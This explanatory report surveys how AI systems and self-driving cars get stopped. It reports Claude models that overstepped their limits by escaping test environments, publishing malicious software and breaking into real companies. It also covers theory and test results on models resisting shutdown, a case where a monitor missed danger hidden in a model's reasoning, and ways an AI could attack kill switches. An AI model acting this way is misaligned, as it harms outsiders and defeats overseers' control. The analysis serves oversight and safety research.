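Soon after the period covered by Perez's data, the US government forced the withdrawal of a leading AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday evening about a report in which its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Neither model had been taken down when the formal order arrived,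 at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

About a day passed between Amazon's call and the loss of access. The shutdown itself took at most four hours and forty minutes, and the rest of that time went to persuasion and deciding whether to issue an order. An administration source complained to Axios that a voluntary fix or pause would have avoided the whole episode.

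The order barred only foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could switch a model off for everyone but not for a particular class of people. To build that narrower control, it would have had to collect information about users before anyone needed it.

The episode shows that a willing company can cut off access to a hosted model for a very large number of people in one evening. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions. Customers had no copy of the weights, so they could not keep using Fable without Anthropic. They still had Anthropic's other models, which made the stop easier to bear.

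But this was an easy test in several ways. The worry was that people would misuse the model, and closing their access addressed that directly. It would not have stopped agents working inside the developer's own network, as OpenAI's were. Nothing tried to evade the shutdown. The weights stayed intact, which was necessary for the models to return. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services, and Anthropic's announcements don't give the time the last session ended on any of these channels or describe what happened to agents that lost their model halfway through a job. So the shutdown was fast, but how much it covered and whether it was confirmed remain largely unknown.

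The stop may also have been unnecessary. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. The government never published evidence of a serious bypass. In its defence, it was dealing with a three-day-old model whose full version was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had no quick way to tell a minor bypass from the first sign of a major one.

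Some US organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable was available worldwide, with the cloud services to follow. The classifier that Anthropic trained before the models returned blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some disruption to users continued after the outage.

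Axios' *Scoop* (2026), written on the fifteenth day, calls the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five US senators warned that customers would avoid building American models into critical work if the models could vanish without notice. They also pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though a share price can rise for many reasons. A damaging false alarm may also make officials and companies hesitate longer over the next alarm.

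### Four break-ins that ended without an alert

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July about its own agents led Anthropic to review its past tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs.

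The search, which had relied on AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the organisation that had examined OpenAI's incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

In all four incidents, Claude was searching for a flag in a practice target, as OpenAI's agents had been. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access. Anthropic describes how each incident ended.

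| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database with a leaked credential | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
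| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its allowance of text |

No alert or person at Anthropic ended any of the runs, although they lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything. The fastest outside response came from PyPI, the public library of Python software to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. By then Mythos had the credential it needed, and the removal did not stop the model, which went on to prepare another package.

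The internal model's decision to stop was probably lucky. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the moment it recognised the company, letting it take up to ten further actions, and it backed away in only 5.5% of the replays. When the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the abort command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other machines and broke into one. A working exit would probably have ended the run before any outsider came to harm.

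Before July, Anthropic mostly checked a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it designed them with those incidents in mind. Its results with older kinds of monitor may be a better guide to how well monitoring would work in a future incident. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have refused 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal model.

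Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos had repeatedly reasoned that the internet was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as posing no real risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In OpenAI's case the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing, but here it hid the danger, so a monitor probably needs to check actions both with and without the reasoning.

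Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. If Anthropic had based the conditions for restarting on its July view, sealing the network would have been enough.

Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July because of a report OpenAI had published two days earlier, a rare example of an incident report leading to a stop. The halt came too late for the organisations that Claude had broken into, one of them six months earlier, but it kept further runs from starting in the same faulty environment.

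It is harder to find out how often models get out of their test environments without doing serious damage. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from his office, records his complaint that the company had not addressed the question. Anthropic's larger scan suggests that there were no other serious cases, but it doesn't give the number he asked for.

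### School buses in Austin

Self-driving cars can keep operating while incident reports about them accumulate. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless taxis in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus.

In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses kept recording Waymo cars driving past stopped buses. On 5 November, Waymo assured the school district, Austin ISD, that software updates had dealt with the problem. The district replied that five more violations had occurred since then. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and again in the afternoon.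 Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service. The word "recall" is misleading here, because in American car regulation it means that the manufacturer must remedy a defect. Waymo's cars kept driving, and the recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

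Waymo's cars also kept passing school buses, including on 12 and 14 January. Education Week (2026) reports that when the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 incidents and was again asking Waymo to stay away during school travel hours. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another case on 25 March. Meanwhile, Waymo expanded its service area in Austin.

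The fixes may have helped somewhat. Five violations occurred in the month or less between Waymo's assurance and the district's letter, and about four more in the next seven weeks or longer, up to 23 January, a period that included the winter holidays. These numbers are too small to show much beyond the fact that the problem continued. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* also concludes that the recall did not fully fix it. He expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

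In Perez's terms, the district had knowledge without authority. Its cameras showed that the fix had failed before the company acknowledged it, but the district could only ask the company to stop.

### Cruise and Tesla

A regulator that can withdraw a company's permit can force it to stop operating a system. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed the accusation. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

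The suspension came 22 days after the accident, which was slower than the Fable order but faster than any action against Waymo. The decision was probably easier because a woman had been badly injured and the regulator no longer trusted the company. The accident also shows why a safe state must be defined carefully, since pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane but is more dangerous when a person is under the car.

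In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA found that the driver-assistance system Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air software update that added more warnings. Owners could keep using Autopilot throughout, so the recall would not count as a stop under Perez's rules. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because of crashes in cars that had received it.

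### When repairing a running system is reasonable

Stopping a system also does harm, sometimes more than the fault would. Programmers lost a tool for 19 days over a bypass that may have mattered very little. If Waymo's cars left the streets, some of their passengers would travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that the Waymo on 12 January was one of six vehicles that passed the same stopped bus. Keeping a system in use also shows whether its repair works. The bus cameras caught the failure of Waymo's fix only because the cars were still on the road, though testing the fix with a parked bus on a test track would have been safer.

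The decision to stop a system should depend on whether it is likely to do more harm each day it runs than its absence would. A nearly finished fix is a weak reason to keep the system running, though companies often give it, because a quick repair shortens the outage as much as it shortens the period of continued harm.

The comparison is easy for a translation program that gets dates wrong. The errors are frequent enough to count and users can correct them, so the developer should fix the program while people use it. The comparison is harder when the feared event is rare and irreversible. Suppose none of the 23 violations in Austin had injured a child. By the usual statistical standard, that record would still be compatible with a chance of up to 12% that any given violation injures someone. An operator couldn't cite the absence of injuries as evidence that continuing is safe.

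A failed repair should also weaken the case for continuing to operate. Waymo could reasonably expect its first software fix to solve the problem, but that expectation deserved less weight after five more violations, and still less after the recall. An operator that wants to keep running during a repair could state in advance how many recurrences would make it stop, and let someone else count them, as the Austin school district was already doing.

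The losses from stopping vary just as much from case to case. When Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations, it lost some testing time, but the tests had been putting outsiders at risk. There was little reason to keep them running during the repair, and the same was true of OpenAI's run on 27 June. Waymo would have lost more from a complete shutdown, but nobody in Austin had asked for one. The district wanted the cars off the road for a few hours before and after the school day, and Waymo could have carried passengers at other times.

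## Where can an AI system be stopped, and what keeps running?

How narrowly an AI system can be stopped depends largely on which part of it someone can access. The Austin school district asked Waymo for a stop covering only a few hours a day. The US government's order in June led to a broad stop because Anthropic could not switch off Fable 5 for foreign nationals alone.

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort kill switches by intervention level, from chips and buildings up to the software and network connections through which an AI system acts. Each level has an intervention owner, the organisation with the technical means to carry out a shutdown order, which may not be the developer. Actions at each level also vary in scale. A network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one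 chip or the whole building.

For an agent running on a hosted model, the main places to intervene are these, from narrow to broad.

| Where | Who holds the switch | What halts | What can keep running | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The user | The current response or command | Helper agents, background jobs | Little, though work may be half finished |
| Harness | Whoever runs the agent software | Every agent in that process | Separate sessions, jobs handed to other systems | Other agents sharing the harness |
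| Credentials and tool permissions | The owner of each account or tool | Access to one service | The agent, and its access elsewhere | Other programs using the same credential |
| A customer's access | The model's provider | All the customer's requests to the model | Ordinary programs the agents wrote, agents on other models | The customer's harmless products |
| Serving cluster | The developer or a cloud company | The model, for everyone the cluster serves | Copies in other regions, derived models | All those customers' work |
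| Network links | Network and data-centre operators | Traffic on the blocked routes | Computation inside, any route they missed | Other services on those routes |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | All computation on the chips | Copies on other chips | Every other job on the chips |
| Data-centre power | The data-centre operator or the electricity company | The building, once backup power ends | Copies in other buildings | Other tenants, possibly the grid |

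### One session and its helpers

Anthropic's Claude Code has separate commands for stopping the main agent and for stopping its background helpers. According to the *Interactive mode* page of the product's manual, pressing Escape interrupts the main agent and keeps the work it has done so far. To stop the helpers, the user presses a different key combination twice within three seconds.

Background sessions and scheduled tasks need to be stopped elsewhere. A background session is a full conversation with the agent, and Anthropic says it keeps running with no terminal window attached. A scheduled task runs in the cloud, so closing the laptop doesn't cancel it. Anthropic offers one screen that lists all background sessions, and a separate command that lists and can stop whatever is running in the background of the current session.

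This is reasonable for a programming tool, since a user who interrupts the main agent to correct it usually wants the helpers to carry on. But someone who presses Escape because the agent is deleting files could easily believe everything has stopped. One Claude Code feature splits a large change among 5 to 30 helpers. If they all run in the background, stopping only the main agent gives a coverage of 3% to 17%.

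### The harness and the credentials

Ending the harness is more thorough than interrupting a session because nothing is left to carry out the model's requests. Revoking a credential leaves the agent running but cuts off its access to one of the services it was using.

Some products combine the two. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but less so for a password the agent found on the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

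Companies can also set automatic limits. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists circuit breakers that halt an agent when it exceeds a spending or request limit, and governance tools that revoke its permissions when it violates a policy.

### An agent halted at 10:15

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's customer records. At 10:00 it receives an access token, a digital pass to the customer database that is valid for one hour. It starts three helpers and gives each a copy of the token. One helper runs inside the main agent's harness, another in a separate session on the same computer, and the third in the cloud.

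At 10:10 the main agent has the database start exporting every record to an outside storage service, which will take 90 minutes. It also schedules a clean-up job, which has its own stored password, for 3:00 every morning. At 10:15 an engineer notices the export and stops the harness.

| | What happens after 10:15 | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Halts | 10:15 |
| Helper in the same harness | Halts | 10:15 |
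| Helper in a separate session | Goes on changing records | Loses the database at 11:00, but runs until someone ends it |
| Helper in the cloud | Goes on changing records | The same |
| Access token | Still opens the database | 11:00 |
| Export | Continues on the database's own servers | 11:40 |
| Nightly job | Runs at 03:00 | Never, unless someone deletes it |

The engineer has reached two of the seven items (29%). The helpers still running have 45 minutes of access left. If each makes one change every ten seconds, they could make 540 more changes in total.

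Revoking the token might end the helpers' access sooner, depending on how the database checks tokens. If it checks each token with the issuing service, the helpers' next request fails. Many systems check only the signature and expiry time in the token itself, which is faster, so a revoked token can keep working until 11:00. The engineer could replace the key that signs the tokens, but this would also lock out everyone else whose token was signed with the old key.

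If a token lasted five minutes and the helpers couldn't renew it, they would keep access for at most five more minutes. But many services also issue a longer-lived credential for renewing the token, and a helper that has one can keep its access long after 11:00.

None of this ends the export, because the database checked the agent's permission when it accepted the job. The engineer has to cancel the export separately and then deal with the records that have already left. TechTarget describes rollback tools that restore a database or set of files to an earlier safe state. These would repair the company's own records but can't retrieve copies from somebody else's storage. Similarly, when PyPI deleted Mythos 5's malicious package from the library, this did not uninstall it from the 15 systems that had already fetched it.

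### Building on someone else's model

A company that builds an agent on another company's model has most of the controls that affect only that agent. It can end sessions, shut down its harness, revoke the credentials it issued and restore its own backups. It can't switch off the model or control other customers' agents, which may be misbehaving in the same way.

The model's developer can refuse the company's requests or withdraw the model from everyone. But it usually doesn't have the company's database password and can't cancel a job scheduled on the company's servers. If the developer had cut off the customer at 10:15 in the example above, all four agents would have lost their model at once, a better result than the engineer achieved. The export and the nightly job would still have run, because neither needs a model.

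Even the agents might have continued. To guard against outages, some companies set up their harness to switch to another supplier's model when the usual one stops responding. The harness may not distinguish a deliberate cut-off from an outage, so the agent could be working again within seconds.

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a provider can respond to misuse of a commercial model by restricting the customer's access or blocking the customer's internet address or harness. But they say that if an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge, owners may have to coordinate several broader interventions at once.

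A developer that runs its own model internally, as OpenAI did in July, holds far more of these switches, while one that licenses out its weights may hold almost none. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model for private use, fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to halt the resulting agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials that nobody has listed, and gives the firm false logs. The scenario shows why a developer's promise to shut down its model may not cover every version of it.

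### Many copies of one model

A popular model runs on a serving cluster, a group of machines that hold copies of its weights and answer requests. Large providers keep clusters in several regions. To keep the service reliable, their software normally restarts a copy that fails, and may redirect its requests to another region in the meantime. If an operator only ends one copy, the software will soon replace it. To make the stop last, the operator has to lower the configured number of copies in every region.

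Derived models are harder to track. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, often with a new name and a different team in charge, and withdrawing the original model doesn't affect it. OpenAI's search for its research models missed one checkpoint until 29 July.

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far. Unplugging a cable is easy, but someone has to know which cables supply the system.

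### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence for later versions, but neither affects files that people have already saved. Ordinary weights contain no authorization check, and if a developer added one in wrapper software, a user could remove it.

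Particular copies can still be stopped. A cloud company can close the account of someone using one for crime, and the police can seize a computer. But each of these actions stops only one operator, and there are many possible operators. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Many small, inconspicuous sites could therefore run a dangerous system that only a few large ones could have trained.

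The practical options therefore come before publication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) surveys ways for governments to halt dangerous AI work and grades how ready each one is. Barnett and his colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of high-risk models. Two methods that might make publication safer are tying a model to particular hardware and preventing users from fine-tuning new dangerous abilities into it. Both get the lowest grade, which means they have no working prototype. Barnett and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and call their grades preliminary.

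Limiting publication has a drawback. Published weights can be run without the developer's involvement, which makes them impossible to recall, but it also let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

### Stopping an agent from outside

An organisation under attack from someone else's agent controls neither the model nor the harness. It can cut its own network's connection to the agent, as Hugging Face did, but the agent can still try elsewhere.

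Cutting the agent off from the whole internet is much harder. Colgan and colleagues list the places where the connection could be cut: the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the data centre's operator. Any route left open gives the agent a way out. Even if every route is cut, the computation inside the data centre continues. If the operator manages the machines over the same links, cutting those links makes it harder to confirm what the agent is doing.

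A stop signal can also be placed where the agent will read it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested this with a benchmark, KILLBENCH. They placed signals in web pages and recorded whether agents carrying out harmful tasks halted. Depending on the combination of signal and model, success ranged from almost never to most of the time. The signals were much less effective when the agent was instructed to ignore them.

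These results are upper bounds because the researchers made sure the agent received the signal, whereas a real agent might skip the page containing it. Every signal they tried also disrupted agents doing legitimate work. A website could limit that disruption by using the signal only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads.

Such signals work because the agent follows instructions from a web page, a weakness that criminals also exploit to hijack agents. Developers are trying to remove this weakness, so the signals may become less effective as agents become more secure. Lee and colleagues see the signals as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated way to tell agents what they may do.

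### Off-switches inside chips

A switch in the chip would work no matter which model was running, including a stolen or downloaded one. Axios traces one version of this idea to a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with an operating licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a dead man's switch that halts a chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. An ordinary "off" command wouldn't be reliable, because a smuggled chip may be in an unknown place with no internet connection.

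Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as routing data. To get permission to keep working, a block generates a random number and sends it through the chip's owner to an authorising body. That body signs the number with a secret key, creating a licence that works only for that block. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops performing its task when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a brief power cut would lock the chip until new licences arrived.

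An attacker would have to disable most of Petrie's blocks without damaging the circuits around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts this with a rival design that puts enforcement in a single guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where one successful break-in could be enough to defeat it. The blocks would also take up little room, since each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Adding 10,000 of them would raise the transistor count of a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion, by about 0.5%.

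How quickly a chip stops depends largely on how long its licence lasts. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work. If a licence covers three days of full-speed operation, a chip that renewed it just before the order to stop could run for three more days. Because the licence limits operations rather than hours, the same chip could run for a month at a tenth of its speed. Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on a much stricter version, in which each data-centre chip must receive a message every minute. That would be quick enough for many emergencies, but a two-minute network fault would halt every chip it affected.

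A chip switch is therefore better suited to keeping stolen or smuggled chips out of use than to ending a break-in already under way. It also can't help with the chips now in data centres, because they were made without it. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls their lowest grade for readiness and give their highest to restricting chips at the data centre, where someone can disconnect them.

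Barnett and colleagues also distinguish three capacities a government might want: restricting training, inference and post-training (further adjustment of a trained model). Restricting training would not stop a dangerous model that already exists, so an emergency stop has to restrict inference.

### Cutting the power

Every AI system needs electricity, but cutting the power is the last step on the escalation ladder that Colgan and colleagues propose. They call it the costliest and least precise step. They argue that it would be most useful for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware when nobody can or will shut down the software.

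Data centres have batteries and generators to keep running when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power did this. A government that orders the electricity company to disconnect a building would therefore also need someone to shut off the generators. If the data centre's operator is willing to do that, it could turn off the machines directly.

A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid for other users. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 gigawatts of demand from PJM, the grid that serves 13 states. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in PJM's history, and that PJM may require data centres to stay connected through disturbances. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports a loss of 3 gigawatts within seconds. 404 Media's *Data Centers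 Are Easy to Build* attributes flickering lights in homes from Washington to Chicago to a data centre's disconnection, apparently in the same event. Although nobody was trying to stop an AI system that day, an order to disconnect many large sites at once could have a similar effect on the grid while the computers inside kept running.

All these methods work only if the system stays in one place long enough to be stopped. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Barnett and colleagues think shutdown is fairly straightforward while an AI system is confined to data centres, but don't know whether it is possible once the system has spread to personal computers. For that case, they suggest studying measures such as shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic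 weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Either measure could do more harm than many of the incidents it would be used to end.

### The switch as a target

A remote switch gives attackers a valuable target. An attacker who stole the keys to Petrie's system could issue unlimited licences, which would make the switch useless. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and blocking the network could halt them until communication returned. Ordinary software carries a similar risk, since anyone who took over the operator's account in a product like MuleSoft's could presumably halt all of a company's agents.

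Petrie proposes a defence against each attack on the chips. Backups in different places protect against deletion, separate keys for different batches of chips limit the damage from one theft, and couriers could carry licences if the network failed. He would also require several independent parties to sign together.

Joint signing in a dead man's switch involves a trade-off that he doesn't discuss. Requiring more signatures makes false permission harder to obtain but makes a hostile shutdown easier. Suppose five governments hold keys. If any four must sign each licence, a thief needs four keys, but any two governments can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If only two must sign, a shutdown takes four refusals, but a thief needs only two keys.

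Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that such switches would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. Petrie's estimate of the chip space needed suggests that a switch would add little to manufacturing costs, but it excludes the cost of running the licensing service and the sales lost to customers who prefer chips without a switch. The fear of a unilateral shutdown is harder to answer. Sharing the keys among countries would prevent one government from issuing licences alone, but a small group of key holders could still block licences by withholding their signatures, unless the number required is well below the number of key holders.

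An AI system might also attack the switch. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order, falsify its operator's monitoring, or persuade or coerce the people who would give the order. Several safeguards could then fail together, because the system would be trying to make them fail. Switches with different owners and separate credentials would make this harder. For example, an agent that had taken over a company's package store would still not control the circuit breaker in the data centre.

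### Harm to bystanders

A broad stop cuts off people who have nothing to do with the incident. A hospital might sort scans with the same hosted model that a criminal uses to write malicious software, and shutting down the serving cluster would halt both. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive intervention that works. That advice is sound when officials know where the danger is coming from, but otherwise a narrow stop may miss it, and trying one switch after another takes time.

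Vermeer expects the cost of a shutdown to make companies reluctant to use even a switch that is trivial to build. Reducing the harm to bystanders would therefore also make a stop more likely. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt daily work around the world. The hospital could keep enough staff trained to sort scans by hand, or arrange for a second supplier's model to take over.

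The second supplier would protect patients, but switching to it automatically could also let a dangerous agent resume work after its provider had cut it off. The hospital could allow automatic switching for sorting scans, where the model only ranks images for a doctor to read. It could require a person's approval before any agent that can change records or send messages moves to another model.

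## Do models stop when they are told to?

An operator can also tell an agent to stop. A cooperative agent may leave its work in better order than a sudden cut-off would, for example by finishing a half-written file. But the request works only if the model complies, whereas an outside mechanism can halt an agent that refuses, as when an engineer ends its process. Even if an agent agrees to stop, a helper it launched may keep running.

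*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, uses one variable for whether the agent decides to obey and another for whether the system and its helpers have shut down. Shutdown compliance, a model's tendency to stop when an authorised person tells it to, concerns only the decision to obey.

Some systems can't resist shutdown, so whether they would comply hardly matters. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know people can shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so. If an agent knows about its off-switch and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down also depends on its goals.

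### Why a system might resist

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, bypassing the human; propose it and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot's objective is to maximise U, the plan's value to the human, but U may be unknown to the robot.

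Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. With a human who never makes mistakes, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

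min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

which is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

A robot that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the human might switch it off by mistake. Human error can also change an uncertain robot's choice. If the human in the example judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 4, which beats acting at once only when q is above two thirds. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will disable the switch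 unless it is uncertain about those preferences.

Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents. The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The second is that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more weight it gives to later results, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This is awkward for developers because long projects need patient agents.

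Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will see disobeying it as worse than running when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem assumes the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself, and Thornley argues that training a reliable aversion to tampering would be hard. So they disagree mainly about what training can instil, which is partly a question for experiments.

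One proposed solution, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad thinks this reduces performance too much. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random whether to press a button that lengthens the game, even if a longer game would let it collect far more coins.

### How ShutdownMod works

The largest test of compliance described here is in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley co-wrote. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it at some point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds. They present the history as the model's own work, although in some cases a different model produced it.

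The study used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with coding agents). It tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 planned tests.

Each model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a signature check first. The instructions included a short code identifying the trusted operator's cryptographic key. If the model asked for a check, the software running the test confirmed that the operator had signed the request, and the model then had to decide whether to stop. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or issued more commands for its task.

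| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Emergency halt from a human overseer | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Outage elsewhere needs the computing resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Requesting team has cancelled the task | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Agent has used 95% of its token (text) budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
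| All requests | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

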